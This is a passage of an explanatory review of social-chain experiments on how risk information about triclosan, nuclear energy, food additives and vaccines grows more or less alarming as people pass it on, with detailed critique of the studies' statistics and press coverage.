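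Because the articles were mostly negative, the experiment can't show whether stressed people avoid bad news or respond less to any news. If they avoid only bad news, a reassuring set of articles should influence them more than others, but nobody in the experiment read one. In a related test in *Judgments and Decisions about Risk* (Popovic, 2019), the dissertation that the stress experiment comes from, people estimated their own chances of misfortunes such as kidney stones or divorce and then saw how common these were. Here the stress test made no difference to how far they revised their estimates. Stress may affect how people respond to alarming prose but not how they respond to a percentage.

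The stress test also had nothing to do with triclosan. During an epidemic, news about the disease may itself cause the stress, and the researchers think people might then pay more attention to warnings instead of less.

### Four warnings for every reassurance

The stress experiment also gives the composition of the articles that started every triclosan chain. Three coders sorted the sentences in people's messages into the same three categories as before, and the researchers compared the results with the articles.

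| | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 55% | 9% | 36% | 0.81 |
| Control group's messages | 44% | 13% | 43% | about 0.77 |
| Stress group's messages | 49% | 14% | 37% | about 0.73 |

The last two signals come from the average percentages. For the controls, 43 divided by the sum of 43 and 13 is about 0.77.

The signal was no stronger in the controls' messages than in the articles, and if anything slightly weaker, even though warnings made up a larger share of the messages. People left out many neutral sentences, as Ben did in the invented example about the preservative, so both warnings and reassurances took up more of what remained. Warnings rose from 36 to 43 percent, or by about a fifth, while reassurances rose from 9 to 13 percent, or by more than two fifths. In this experiment, the first retelling preserved the reassuring side at least as well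 as the alarming side. If the triclosan chains amplified the signal because people prefer to pass on bad news, that preference did not appear when people wrote a message straight after reading the articles.

Someone who has 17 minutes to write may try harder to be fair than someone who is chatting. A preference for bad news might also appear only when people have to rely on someone else's short account.

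Stress lowered the signal by a further 0.075, after the researchers allowed for gender and initial concern. Ten extra points of initial concern raised the signal by about 0.03, so the stress test had roughly the same effect on a message as making its writer 25 points less concerned. Stress didn't change how strongly people slanted messages towards their own opinion. Cortisol helped to account for the smaller rise in concern, but not for the milder messages.

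The articles contained four warnings for every reassurance. The press release that innovations report reprinted accurately describes them as presenting alternative views, from scientific evaluations to very personal opinions, but they did not give each side equal space. Popovic and colleagues themselves say the articles' overall message was rather concerning. Jagiello and Hills, by contrast, started their chains with 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

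In the triclosan chains, information that was already alarming became more so, though the signal of 0.81 in the articles left limited room for it to rise. The chains therefore can't show that conversation makes balanced information alarming.

A one-sided source can also start the feedback loop in a group that isn't worried. Suppose people start out fairly relaxed, with a view of 0.30, and hear a message with a signal of 0.81. According to the influence equation, their view rises to about 0.53, just above the tipping point. They then become slightly more likely to add warnings than to drop them, even though they have no special preference for bad news.

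Chance has a similar effect on individual chains. If a message has eight warnings and two reassurances, and each statement has a 0.2 chance of disappearing at each retelling, then after five retellings there is about a 45 percent chance that both reassurances have gone and about a 4 percent chance that all eight warnings have. The average signal over many such chains would stay at 0.8, even though listeners in nearly half of them would hear no reassurance, because the reassurances that survive in other chains make up a larger share of the shortened messages.

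A fair summary of strong evidence against a chemical would contain more warnings than reassurances, so the four-to-one ratio doesn't mean that the articles exaggerated the danger.

### The missing 0.14

Moussaïd and colleagues took their influence factor from a graph with one point for each volunteer. The horizontal axis shows how much more negative the message was than the volunteer's prior view, and the vertical axis shows how much the volunteer's view changed. The line they fitted is

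$$\text{change in view} = 0.45 \times (\text{signal} - \text{prior view}) - 0.14.$$

The model keeps the 0.45 but leaves out the 0.14, so a message that exactly matches a person's view has no effect on them. On the fitted line, the same message makes them less worried by 0.14, a large change given that the average volunteer's view moved by only 0.19 in either direction.

The line crosses zero where the signal exceeds the prior view by $0.14 / 0.45$, about 0.31. A volunteer with the average prior view of 0.65 would therefore become more worried only after hearing a message with a signal above 0.96, which contains hardly any reassurance. At the articles' signal of 0.81, the model predicts that this volunteer's view will rise to 0.72, while the line predicts a fall to 0.58.

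The volunteers may therefore have become less worried on average. The figure of 0.19 doesn't show whether they did, because it counts a rise and a fall of the same size equally. But a line fitted in the usual way passes through the average of the data, so average concern can have risen only if the average message was at least 0.31 more negative than the average prior view. That would again require a signal of about 0.96. If the first speakers produced messages with a signal of 0.77, as the controls did in the stress experiment, the decline curves for positive and negative sentences imply a signal of about 0.88 by the tenth position. On the fitted line, signals in that range correspond to an average fall in concern of between 0.04 and 0.09. This is an inference from the graph and from a different group of people, but it suggests that the message signal rose along the chains while the volunteers'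 questionnaire ratings fell slightly.

The fall may come entirely from the mismatch between the two questionnaires, since only the second asked about triclosan itself. With an influence factor of 0.45, the mismatch would explain all of the missing 0.14 if people had started out about 0.25 less worried about triclosan than about chemicals in general. The volunteers' starting view of triclosan would then have been about 0.40 instead of 0.65. A person who finished at 0.58 would have become more worried by 0.18, even though the questionnaires appear to show a fall of 0.07.

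Popovic's dissertation provides a way to test this explanation, because participants in the stress experiment answered both kinds of question before reading. Their concern about chemicals in daily products averaged about 44 out of 100 in both groups, which was higher than their concern about triclosan by about 17 points in the control group and 12 in the stress group. If the researchers had used the question about chemicals as the starting point, as in 2015, they would have found a rise of about 6 points instead of 23 in the control group, and a fall of about 1 point instead of a rise of 11 in the stress group. These differences are smaller than the 25 points needed to explain the missing 0.14 completely, but they would explain roughly half of it.

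The slope of 0.45 is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers subtracted the first rating from both the signal and the second rating, so any error in it affects both axes of the graph. A volunteer who carelessly marks the first line too far towards "extremely dangerous", then marks the second more carefully, will appear to have heard a relatively reassuring message and calmed down. Enough such errors create an upward slope even if the messages have no influence. A slope of about 0.45 would appear even if second ratings were unrelated to both the message and the first ratings, provided the signals volunteers heard had a standard deviation of 0.24, close to the 0.22 for their first ratings.

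Popovic and colleagues point out that their control group's influence factor of 0.43 is very similar to the earlier 0.45, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.45 is the slope of a line that also includes the −0.14, while the 0.43 comes from group averages and an equation without it. The complete 2015 line predicts a rise of about 11 points for the controls, less than half the actual rise. The stress experiment therefore supports the model's equation better than it supports the line that the 0.45 came from. It also gives another reason to suspect the first questionnaire of 2013, since much of the discrepancy goes away when people rate the same chemical both times.

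If the volunteers' starting view was actually lower, at 0.40, the tipping point in the simulation would be a signal of about 0.62. A neutral message would then become more reassuring on average as they passed it on, while the articles, at 0.81, would still become more alarming. In that case, the one-sided articles must have started the rise in the signal, because the volunteers' existing wariness would not explain it.

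Jagiello and Hills avoided the problem by asking about the same hazard before and after. Perceived risk rose by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by less among people who already knew more about the subject.

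## Nuclear energy and food additives: dread, and giving people the facts again

Jagiello and Hills, psychologists at the University of Warwick, started their chains with balanced articles, unlike the triclosan chains, which let them test whether people make balanced information more alarming. They compared nuclear energy, a dread risk, with food additives, which worry people less. Partway along each chain, they gave one person the original articles to see whether this would make the message balanced again.

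### Fourteen chains, each with a fork

The experiment ran online, with seven chains on nuclear energy and seven on food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles from outlets such as the BBC, the Daily Mail and National Geographic, then wrote a message for the second person, who wrote one for the third, and so on. The researchers matched the two sets of articles closely. Each set had about 1,500 words, took just under nine minutes to read, and contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, which gives a signal of 0.50.

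After the fifth position, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message, while in the other, a different sixth person received that message and the four articles. Both branches continued to a seventh and an eighth person, who each saw only the previous person's message. Each chain therefore needed 11 people, five before the split and three in each branch, for a total of 154 across all the chains. The researchers recruited them through social media groups and in public places connected with the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg. Most were in their early twenties, and they took part for a chance to win a £20 voucher.

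No participant read the articles twice. "Re-exposure" here means giving the original articles to someone later in the chain. The sixth person in the "informed" branch hadn't read them before, and had encountered the subject in the experiment only through another participant's message. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond when someone corrects a view they have already passed on.

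Before reading anything, participants rated how much they knew about the subject, how concerned they would be about a particular development, and how dangerous they thought the hazard was. They rated the danger again after writing. An experimenter who knew the hypothesis coded every message, and five helpers who did not know it together coded every message a second time. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly.

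### Nuclear messages were more negative

Across all positions, the message signal averaged 0.74 for nuclear energy and 0.65 for food additives. With both topics combined, it was higher from the fifth position onward than in the first four, so the chains amplified the message signal. When Jagiello and Hills tested the topics separately, the signal changed significantly with position for nuclear energy but not for food additives. They concluded that negativity rises faster for dreaded topics. In *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation*, Hills (2018) later described the amplification as "substantially larger" for nuclear power.

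A significant result for one topic and not the other doesn't show that the topics differ. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this error. Suppose the signal rises by 0.30 in one group of chains and by 0.15 in another, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 0.10. The first rise is significant because it is three standard errors from zero, while the second, at one and a half, is not. But the rises differ by only 0.15, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so chance could easily account for it.

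The right test is for an interaction, which here means that the gap between the topics changed from one position to the next. Jagiello and Hills ran this test and found no significant interaction (F = 0.62, p = 0.62). The F statistic compares the pattern in the data with the amount of random variation, and chance alone usually produces a value of about 1. (The degrees of freedom they give for this analysis don't fit the design, so the reporting contains a mistake, but an F below 1 would not be significant in any case.) Their results therefore support the claim that people wrote more negative messages about nuclear energy, but not that those messages became negative faster.

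The food messages did not stay balanced either. They averaged 0.65, while the articles had a signal of 0.50, and given how little the messages varied, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The separate test for food compared the positions only with one another, so it would miss a shift made by the first person. It also ignored the order of the positions, and most positions had only seven messages, so a small, steady rise would be hard to detect. By this count of statements, people made balanced articles more alarming on both topics.

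People's danger ratings rose by similar amounts for nuclear energy and food additives (p = 0.81), so dread made no visible difference to risk perception. This result compares each person's ratings before and after, so it doesn't show whether people late in a chain ended up more worried than people near the start.

### Dread is one difference among many

Even the higher level of negativity in the nuclear chains may have little to do with dread. To check that people dreaded nuclear energy more, Jagiello and Hills asked them how concerned they would be about a new development. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.48 for nuclear energy and 0.36 for food additives. But people in the nuclear chains had to imagine a new power station near their home, while those in the food chains had to imagine an article about a national increase in additives. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge that the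 power station may have seemed more personally relevant, though they add that people eat food every day. Neither question covered whether the hazard was uncontrollable, involuntary or catastrophic, so the check measured concern rather than dread as Slovic defined it.

The articles also differed in ways that a count of statements doesn't capture. The warnings about nuclear energy included the dead pine forest around Chernobyl and the thousands of children near Fukushima with cysts or nodules on their thyroids. Much of the case for nuclear energy came from an article about economics, which reported, for instance, that an average plant pays about $16 million a year in state and local taxes. The food articles had livelier reassurances, such as that E300 is only vitamin C and that apples contain cyanide. Readers of the nuclear articles may have left out the tax revenue because it was dull. If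 so, a dreaded hazard with more interesting benefits might have produced a lower signal.

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, found a way to separate dread from the facts about a hazard. They asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources that would cut carbon emissions. Everyone saw the same information about the risks of each technology, but only half saw a label showing which one was nuclear power. Those who saw the label made nuclear power's share of the electricity mix 6.6 percentage points smaller than the others did. The label may have reminded people of the cost of reactors as well as frightening them.

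Researchers could use this design in chains, giving half of them articles about "nuclear power" and the rest the same articles about an unnamed technology. Jagiello and Hills suggest something similar, using an invented hazard with the characteristics of a dread risk. Participants would not have heard of an invented hazard, whereas people had been talking about nuclear energy and food additives for decades before the experiment.

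The statistical evidence for the gap between the topics is also weaker than it appears. Jagiello and Hills compared 77 nuclear messages with 77 food messages as if they were independent. But everyone after the first position based their message on someone else's, so an unusually gloomy writer at position two could affect all nine people further down. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis. In their example, researchers measure ten patients twice and then treat them as 20 people, which lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44.

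Jagiello and Hills's own figures allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Each writer carried over a little more than half of any extra negativity in the message they received. In a chain of this shape, that would give pairs of messages an average correlation of about 0.2. The 154 messages would then be equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the t statistic for the difference between topics would fall from 2.9 to about 1.7, below the usual threshold of about 2. The rise along the nuclear chains is less vulnerable because it comes from comparing positions within the same chains.

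### Reading the articles at position six

The articles changed what the sixth person wrote. The table compares the two branches. The last row covers only the nuclear chains because the food chains showed no reliable rise for the articles to reverse.

| At position six | Message only | Message and articles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements distorted | 61% | 20% | 0.003 |
| New statements | 41% | 78% | not given |
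| Signal above position one, in standard errors | about 4.8 | about 3.3 | 0.157 |

The articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. Distortion fell by two thirds. The rate of new statements nearly doubled, but most of the additions were probably restored facts, because distortion fell at the same time. Jagiello and Hills counted a statement as new if it was missing from the previous message, so a fact that the second person had dropped and the sixth restored from the articles would count as new, as would something the sixth person made up. The sixth person dropped statements from the previous message at about the same rate in both branches.

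In the nuclear chains, the signal was significantly higher at both sixth positions than at the first, and the two sixth positions did not differ significantly from each other. Jagiello and Hills concluded that balanced information was ineffective against negativity, and Hills described amplified risk as "resilient" to such information. People who repeat the finding often say that the facts did nothing. This ignores the improvement in accuracy and overstates what the experiment found about negativity.

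Jagiello and Hills don't give the average signals at these positions, so the last row of the table is a rough reconstruction from their p-values. The average signal was about 4.8 standard errors above that of the first position for writers who had only the message, and about 3.3 above it for those who also had the articles. (These distances imply an overall F statistic of about 12, and the actual figure was 11.8, so the reconstruction is probably close.) The articles therefore removed about 30 percent of the rise in the signal (1.5 of the 4.8 standard errors).

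This estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only seven chains. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from the articles increasing the rise by about an eighth to reducing it by three quarters. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of finding a significant effect only if the articles reduced the rise by at least about 60 percent. Detecting a true reduction of 30 percent with the same reliability would take about 25 nuclear chains.

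Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a high p-value can't show there is no effect, because it is calculated by assuming there is none and working out how surprising the data would then be. Halsey notes that around half of scientific papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. To get such evidence, a researcher can choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the real effect is smaller. If removing a quarter of the rise would matter, the results from the nuclear chains do not pass this test, because they are compatible with a much larger benefit.

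Analyzing the same data in pairs might also have helped. The researchers compared the two groups as if they were unrelated, but the two sixth people in each chain had received the same message. Comparing them with each other would have removed the differences between chains from the comparison.

There is stronger evidence that the informed writers were still more negative than the first writers (p = 0.004). Both groups had just read the same balanced articles, but only the informed writers had also read a message from another participant. The articles may have reduced the effect of that message, but they did not eliminate it.

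### Why the slant might survive

Jagiello and Hills suggest that a message becomes easier to pass on as people retell it. They cite an experiment in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008), where people learned artificial languages passed down a chain of earlier learners. The languages gradually became easier to learn, though nobody set out to improve them. Similarly, a message that five people have retold from memory contains the parts that people find easy to understand and repeat, while 1,500 words of journalism have not been through this selection.

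The distortion figures don't fit this explanation well. If messages became easier to pass on, people late in a chain should garble them less. But people in sixth position who had only the message distorted 61 percent of statements, compared with averages of 43 percent for the nuclear chains and 46 percent for the food chains. One position is too little evidence to reject the explanation, but the triclosan chains don't fit it well either, because people distorted facts at about the same rate throughout. The explanation also needs another step, because a message can be easy to repeat without being frightening. Hills supplies that step with negativity bias, which he treats as one of several forces that influence what people pass on.

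Their second suggestion is that people give more weight to messages from other people than to articles. Someone who has just learned from a fellow participant that nuclear power is dangerous may read the articles for confirmation, noticing the point about children's thyroids and skipping the one about taxes. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody received the same message attributed to a newspaper. A simpler check would be to count how many of the restored facts were warnings. If readers had picked evenly from the articles, about half would have been warnings.

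Jagiello and Hills had also expected fear to weaken the effect of the facts. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for people's tendency to judge a danger by how it makes them feel and give less attention to the facts. A frightened reader might treat balanced articles as a source of 21 more warnings, and giving them out would then make matters worse. The estimated 30 percent reduction suggests that the articles helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase.

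### Why one corrected message is soon undone

Jagiello and Hills also looked at what predicted the signal of each person's message. They fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once, to the 140 people who had received a message from someone else. With everything on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

$$\text{sent} = 0.381 + 0.565 \times \text{received} + 0.188 \times \text{initial concern} - 0.362 \times \text{knowledge}.$$

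"Sent" and "received" are message signals, and "initial concern" is the person's first danger rating. The equation accounts for about 46 percent of the variation between messages. Of two otherwise similar people, the one who received a signal 0.10 higher would send a signal about 0.06 higher.

The equation can illustrate what might happen in a long chain, but this isn't a result of the experiment, because the regression describes correlations and doesn't establish causes. Suppose everyone has an initial concern of 0.5 and the first writer receives a balanced message. In the table, everyone's knowledge score is 0.3 in one chain and 0.7 in the other.

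| Message | Knowledge 0.3 | Knowledge 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Received by first writer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sent by first writer | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fifth | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Level it approaches | 0.84 | 0.51 |

In the first chain, the terms other than the received signal add up to 0.366. The signal stops rising when a writer sends exactly what they received:

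$$\text{level} = \frac{0.366}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.84.$$

This level depends on the people in the chain, not on the first message. A completely alarming message would fall to 0.84, and a completely reassuring one would rise to it.

Suppose the chain has settled at 0.84 and one person studies the evidence and sends a perfectly balanced message. The next three people send 0.65, 0.73 and 0.78. Each writer keeps 56.5 percent of the remaining correction, so only 18 percent of the original correction is left after three retellings. Even if the articles had completely restored the balance at position six, the eighth person's message would have been most of the way back to the old level. A lasting change would require something that affects every writer, such as attaching the articles to every message.

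The equation also suggests how dread could affect every retelling without widening the gap between the topics at every step. If nuclear energy led each writer to add the same small amount of negativity, more than four fifths of the eventual gap would be there by the third message. The gap would hardly change after that, so the test for an interaction would probably miss the effect. The experiment doesn't establish that dread works this way.

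### Knowledge as a brake

In the illustration, knowledge determines whether a message stays balanced or becomes mostly warnings. But a chain in which everyone scores 0.7 is at the edge of the data, since the highest score in the experiment was 0.71. On the questionnaire, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 meant that a person had followed the news coverage, while scores above 0.6 meant that they studied a relevant science and kept up with new findings. The equation can also give impossible results for knowledge scores below those in the table. With no knowledge and the same initial concern, the signal would approach 1.09, but it is a fraction and cannot exceed 1.

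Knowledge may also restrain messages less when the topic is nuclear energy. In the nuclear chains alone, the link between knowledge and the message sent was not significant (p = 0.099), and the equation for those chains gives a level of about 0.65 instead of 0.51 when knowledge is 0.7. The link was stronger for food additives, but the difference between the topics could again be due to chance.

A single knowledgeable person makes little lasting difference in this calculation. If a chain of people with scores of 0.3 has settled at 0.84 and someone with a score of 0.7 joins, that person sends a message of about 0.70. The next two people send 0.76 and 0.80.

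Knowledge may protect people's opinions as well. In a second regression, Jagiello and Hills predicted how much each person's danger rating changed. It rose by 0.45 for each unit of received signal, and fell by 0.51 for each unit of initial concern and by 0.20 for each unit of knowledge. The influence equation from the triclosan study predicts that the first two numbers should be equal and opposite, and they nearly are. Jagiello and Hills think that worried people changed less because they were already near the top of the scale. The influence equation offers another reason, which is that their views were already closer to the message. Careless first ratings could also have contributed. (The published table repeats all twelve standard errors from the regression on messages, presumably by mistake, so the precision of these figures is unclear.)

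People who said they knew more were also less responsive to how negative the message was. The correlation between the signal they received and the change in their danger rating was 0.54 among the third who rated their knowledge lowest and 0.34 among the third who rated it highest. Jagiello and Hills found a significant interaction for opinions (p = 0.046) but not for the messages people wrote (p = 0.09), and suggest that expertise may protect what people believe more than what they pass on. Those two p-values are too close to support the distinction. They do have evidence that people who reported more knowledge sent less negative messages overall.

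These findings depend on people's own estimates of what they knew. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, 2022) found that the strongest opponents of a scientific consensus tended to know least about the subject while believing they knew most. Nuclear power was among the issues, according to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*. The problem may be smaller here, because Jagiello and Hills tied their scale to specific things, such as having read one book or more than five articles. If high scores had mostly reflected overconfidence, they would probably have accompanied more alarming messages about nuclear energy, but they accompanied milder ones.

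Even accurate scores would leave the cause uncertain. A physics student may write calmly about reactors because they understand the technology, or because they already liked it and chose physics for that reason. Teaching half the volunteers about the subject before the chains began would distinguish between these explanations.

### The press release

The University of Warwick's press release for the experiment, *Bad news becomes hysteria in crowds, new research shows*, refers to stories about terrorism, disease outbreaks and natural disasters. None of the chains dealt with these, except where the nuclear articles mentioned the tsunami at Fukushima. The release does not mention food additives, so a reader would not learn that the researchers compared two topics or that the rise along the chain was significant for only one of them. According to the release, stories about dreaded topics became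 more negative "in every chain", but the paper's statistical tests are on averages over seven chains.

The release leaves out even more about re-exposure. It says that giving the sixth person the articles had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook, but it doesn't mention the branch in which the sixth person didn't receive them, or the large fall in distortion. Someone who relied on the release would conclude that showing people the original facts is pointless, although it made their messages considerably more accurate.

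In the release, Hills also says that information becomes more resistant to correction the more people share it. The experiment didn't test this, because Jagiello and Hills gave the articles only to the sixth person in each chain. They would have had to give them to the third person in some chains and the eighth in others, then compare the results.

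## Flu vaccination chains that did not amplify fear

Giese, Neth and colleagues (2020) reported in *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers* that the message signal did not rise along the flu vaccination chains, although it had risen along both the triclosan and the nuclear energy chains. Several of the triclosan researchers had expected it to rise for flu vaccination too, a subject on which many people already have firm opinions before any experiment begins.

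According to *Immune to influence*, a University of Konstanz article about the experiment, the researchers had expected like-minded people to become more extreme as they passed messages to one another. They had also expected this to happen much more among opponents of the vaccine, because warnings had outlasted reassurances in the triclosan chains.

### Three people, for or against

The researchers screened 1,859 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and chose 208 who opposed flu vaccination and 221 who favoured it, enough for 143 chains of three. In some chains all three people had the same attitude, and others mixed supporters and opponents.

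The first person read and rated several short pieces of information about the vaccine, which the researchers had chosen either to agree with that person's attitude or to contradict it. The first person then sent the second whatever they wanted, including points of their own. The second person rated the message and wrote to the third.

The researchers could isolate one part of what people mean by an echo chamber. *Vaccine Hesitancy in Taiwan*, a study of social networks, distinguishes "chambering", in which like-minded people gather, from "echoing", in which they then influence each other. On social media both happen at once, so an observer who finds an extreme group can't easily tell whether its members became extreme through discussion or were already extreme when they joined. In this experiment the researchers chose who went into each chain, so any difference between like-minded and mixed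 chains would have had to come from echoing.

### Hardly anything got past the first person

The first person in each chain passed on very little of the material. "Almost everything disappears immediately," co-author Hansjörg Neth told the University of Konstanz. By contrast, in the triclosan chain that the researchers mapped in detail, nearly half of the first speaker's facts reached the next person.

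People tended to pass on information that fit their own attitude, but their messages as a whole were not biased against vaccination. They found information more convincing when it agreed with them, and their views of the vaccine's risks barely changed after they read someone else's message. Giese and colleagues found no amplification of anti-vaccine attitudes, and the arguments in like-minded chains were no more extreme than those in mixed ones.

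*The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers* also reports that the arguments people shared depended on their prior attitudes, regardless of the arguments they had received, which helps to explain the other results. Without the carry-over from message to message that Jagiello and Hills found, a chain is three people stating their opinions one after another. A reader of the third person's message could guess that person's attitude but not what the first person had read.

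Neth was surprised that such selective people did not become more polarised. The computer model from the triclosan study predicts that they would. Suppose opponents whose minds never change pass on a message with ten warnings and ten reassurances. In the model, each speaker adds one warning and drops one reassurance, so the signal rises by 0.05 each time, from 0.50 to 1 at the tenth speaker. The people in the flu chains instead discarded nearly all of the message at once. The first person's message was probably about as one-sided as that person, so the next like-minded person had little to remove.

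The university's headline, which calls people "immune to influence", is too strong, and so is the article's claim that they simply ignore whatever doesn't match their opinion. The paper describes them as reluctant to change their views, and each of them responded to only one message from a stranger. *Social networks and vaccination*, a 2026 review of how vaccination attitudes spread, points out that people may need to hear something several times, or from several people they know, before they act on it.

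The comparison between like-minded and mixed chains could also have missed a modest effect. If about half of the 143 chains were like-minded, a test on their final messages would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of like-mindedness, but it can't rule out a small one that builds up over months of reading the same forum.

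### Warnings on both sides

The flu chains don't show that people had no negativity bias, because a frightening statement about flu vaccination can support either side. A story about a bad reaction to the injection is an argument against it, while a story about a relative in hospital with flu is an argument for it. If people prefer to pass on bad news, they could pass on both kinds of story equally often, and the messages would show no tilt against vaccination. This is less likely with triclosan, since nearly every frightening statement about it is a point against the chemical.

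An earlier experiment deliberately made both the case for a vaccine and the case against it frightening. In *An experimental investigation into the transmission of antivax attitudes*, Jiménez, Stubbersfield and Tehrani (2018) invented a disease called dipherpox and wrote a magazine-style article in which a doctor and a father disagreed about the vaccine for it. In half the chains, the doctor defended the vaccine, and the father described how his baby screamed at the injection and later could not breathe. In the other half, the father supported the vaccine because the disease had done this to his baby, and the doctor opposed it on medical grounds. Sixty-four people, all neutral or favourable towards vaccines in general, formed 16 chains of four. Each person read the article or the previous person's version, then wrote down as much as they could remember.

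The cases for and against the vaccine survived about equally well, although the researchers had expected the case against it to survive better. In ten of the 16 chains, the fourth person still described two opposing views of the vaccine. Of the 64 participants, 25 said they would refuse it, but people late in the chain were no more likely to refuse than people at the start.

These results may show a small advantage for the anti-vaccine side. People retained clearly more of the father's account than of the doctor's when the father opposed the vaccine, but similar amounts of both when he supported it. If only the speaker mattered, the father should have had the same lead in both cases. However, the researchers' statistical comparison favoured an explanation based on the speaker alone, and 16 chains are too few to settle such a subtle difference.

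### Why flu was different

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain why some amplified the message signal and others did not.

| | Triclosan | Nuclear energy, food additives | Dipherpox vaccine | Flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | up to 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Task | talk freely | write a message | write down everything remembered | send anything, online |
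| Hazard | almost unknown | familiar | invented | familiar |
| Prior views | mostly unformed | varied | neutral or pro-vaccine | clearly for or against |
| Starting material | four warnings per reassurance | balanced | balanced | agreed or disagreed with the first reader |
| Result | signal rose | signal rose, reliably only for nuclear | no clear anti-vaccine tilt | no anti-vaccine tilt |

The short chains are an obvious suspect. On the triclosan curves, an experiment that stopped at the third position would see only about half of the rise in the signal. But extra people make a difference only if they build on what they receive. Suppose the flu participants had carried over a fifth of any slant in the message, instead of none. After three messages, the distance left to the chain's eventual level would be

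$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or less than 1 percent of the original distance. Seven more people would have changed almost nothing.

Amplification can also occur when people write their messages, as it did in Jagiello and Hills's experiment. *From Storytelling to Facebook* found that negative and threatening content survived better than neutral content in a separate set of written chains. The online setting may explain why so little got past the first person in the flu vaccination chains. An online worker can send one line and move on, while a volunteer sitting opposite a stranger has to keep a conversation going.

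The triclosan volunteers were also free to say what they liked, so free choice alone can't account for the difference. But people's attitudes do seem to have their effect when they choose what to say. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women, some who supported vaccination and some who opposed it, to imagine a one-year-old child with a list of symptoms. Some read that a vaccine had caused the symptoms, and others that the disease had. In a surprise memory test, opponents of vaccination did not remember the vaccine's side effects any better than supporters did. A listed symptom such as "vomiting" is easier to recall than an argument, but the result suggests that people in the flu chains chose to leave out opposing points rather than simply forgetting them.

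People choosing what to pass on don't always prefer bad news. *Framing Messages for Vaccination Supporters* (Altay and Mercier, 2020) reports seven experiments with 2,761 supporters of vaccination. Participants were more willing to pass on a statement when it was worded positively rather than negatively, though they remembered it no better. Whether the statement argued for or against vaccines made little difference. This doesn't fit well with the flu chains. Supporters in those chains may have sent pro-vaccine points partly because the points sounded positive, but that can't explain why opponents sent anti-vaccine points.

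Familiarity predicts the results poorly. Nuclear energy is familiar and its chains became more negative, while dipherpox was completely unknown and its chains showed no clear tilt. (The dipherpox participants did have views about vaccines in general, and these were the best predictor of whether they would accept the new one.)

The firmness of people's opinions is a more promising explanation. The triclosan articles readily changed the views of the control group that Popovic and colleagues tested, but speakers' opinions had little effect on how they slanted the message. Flu vaccination showed the reverse pattern. People's attitudes clearly affected what they sent, but the influence factor must have been close to zero. In both cases, one half of the feedback loop was too weak for a slant to grow quickly.

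The flu experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it included no undecided people for comparison. Helge Giese, the lead author, recommends that health campaigns concentrate on people who have not made up their minds. This advice is sensible, but it rests on how stubborn the decided participants were. A simple test would be to give the same material to chains of people who have no strong view of the flu vaccine.

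The closest attempt is Dolick's doctoral dissertation, *Have You Heard of Cell-Cultured Meat?*, which used chains to test whether people with firmer attitudes pass on different information. People who were more certain tended to share more, and those with unfavourable or extreme attitudes tended to share more information that agreed with their views, but none of these differences was significant. In a second study, neither the first person's attitude nor their message had a detectable effect on what the second person shared. Few people can have had settled opinions about cell-cultured meat, so if unsettled opinions were enough for a message to influence what people share, the second study should have found some effect.

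### Getting the numbers passed on

The flu chains lost nearly all of the supplied information, but some kinds of information may be easier to pass on than others. In *Determinants of information diffusion in online communication on vaccination*, Giese, Neth and Gaissmaier (2021) looked for characteristics that make people more likely to share a message. They collected 63 messages about flu vaccination and showed each of 208 people a random 15, so about 50 people judged each one. Participants rated how understandable, trustworthy, persuasive, familiar and informative each message was, how positive or negative it was, and how strongly it stirred their emotions. They then said which messages they would share with later participants.

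Scientific information about how well the vaccine works did badly. People found it hard to understand, and it did not spread well.

Such numbers confuse people because the same result can be stated in several ways. In an invented example, 4 in 100 unvaccinated people catch flu in a winter, compared with 2 in 100 vaccinated people. A writer could truthfully say that the vaccine is 50 percent effective, that it lowers the risk by two percentage points, or that 50 people must be vaccinated to prevent one case. With an icon array, the writer doesn't have to choose, because readers see two grids of 100 small figures, with four coloured in on one grid and two on the other.

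In their second study, the researchers showed 758 people a selection of nine messages and varied how they presented the effectiveness figures. Icon arrays made the figures easier to understand, which the researchers conclude could make people more willing to share them. The evidence for better understanding is more direct than the evidence for wider sharing, but it relies on participants' own ratings, and some may have overestimated how well they understood the icon arrays. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* describes a randomised study in which seeing the numbers this way also reassured people.

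Both flu studies of messages stopped at the first decision to share, and the dipherpox chains suggest that figures are more likely to be lost or distorted after that. The first people in those chains recalled as much from the doctor, who gave the hard facts, as from the father. People in the second position recalled about one and a half times as much from the father as from the doctor, and those in the fourth recalled nearly twice as much. Jiménez and colleagues also traced how one of the doctor's figures changed. The article stated that 95 percent of the population had received the vaccine. One person turned this into a 95 percent success rate, and a later person wrote that around 5 percent of babies suffered "alarming side effects", including brain swelling.

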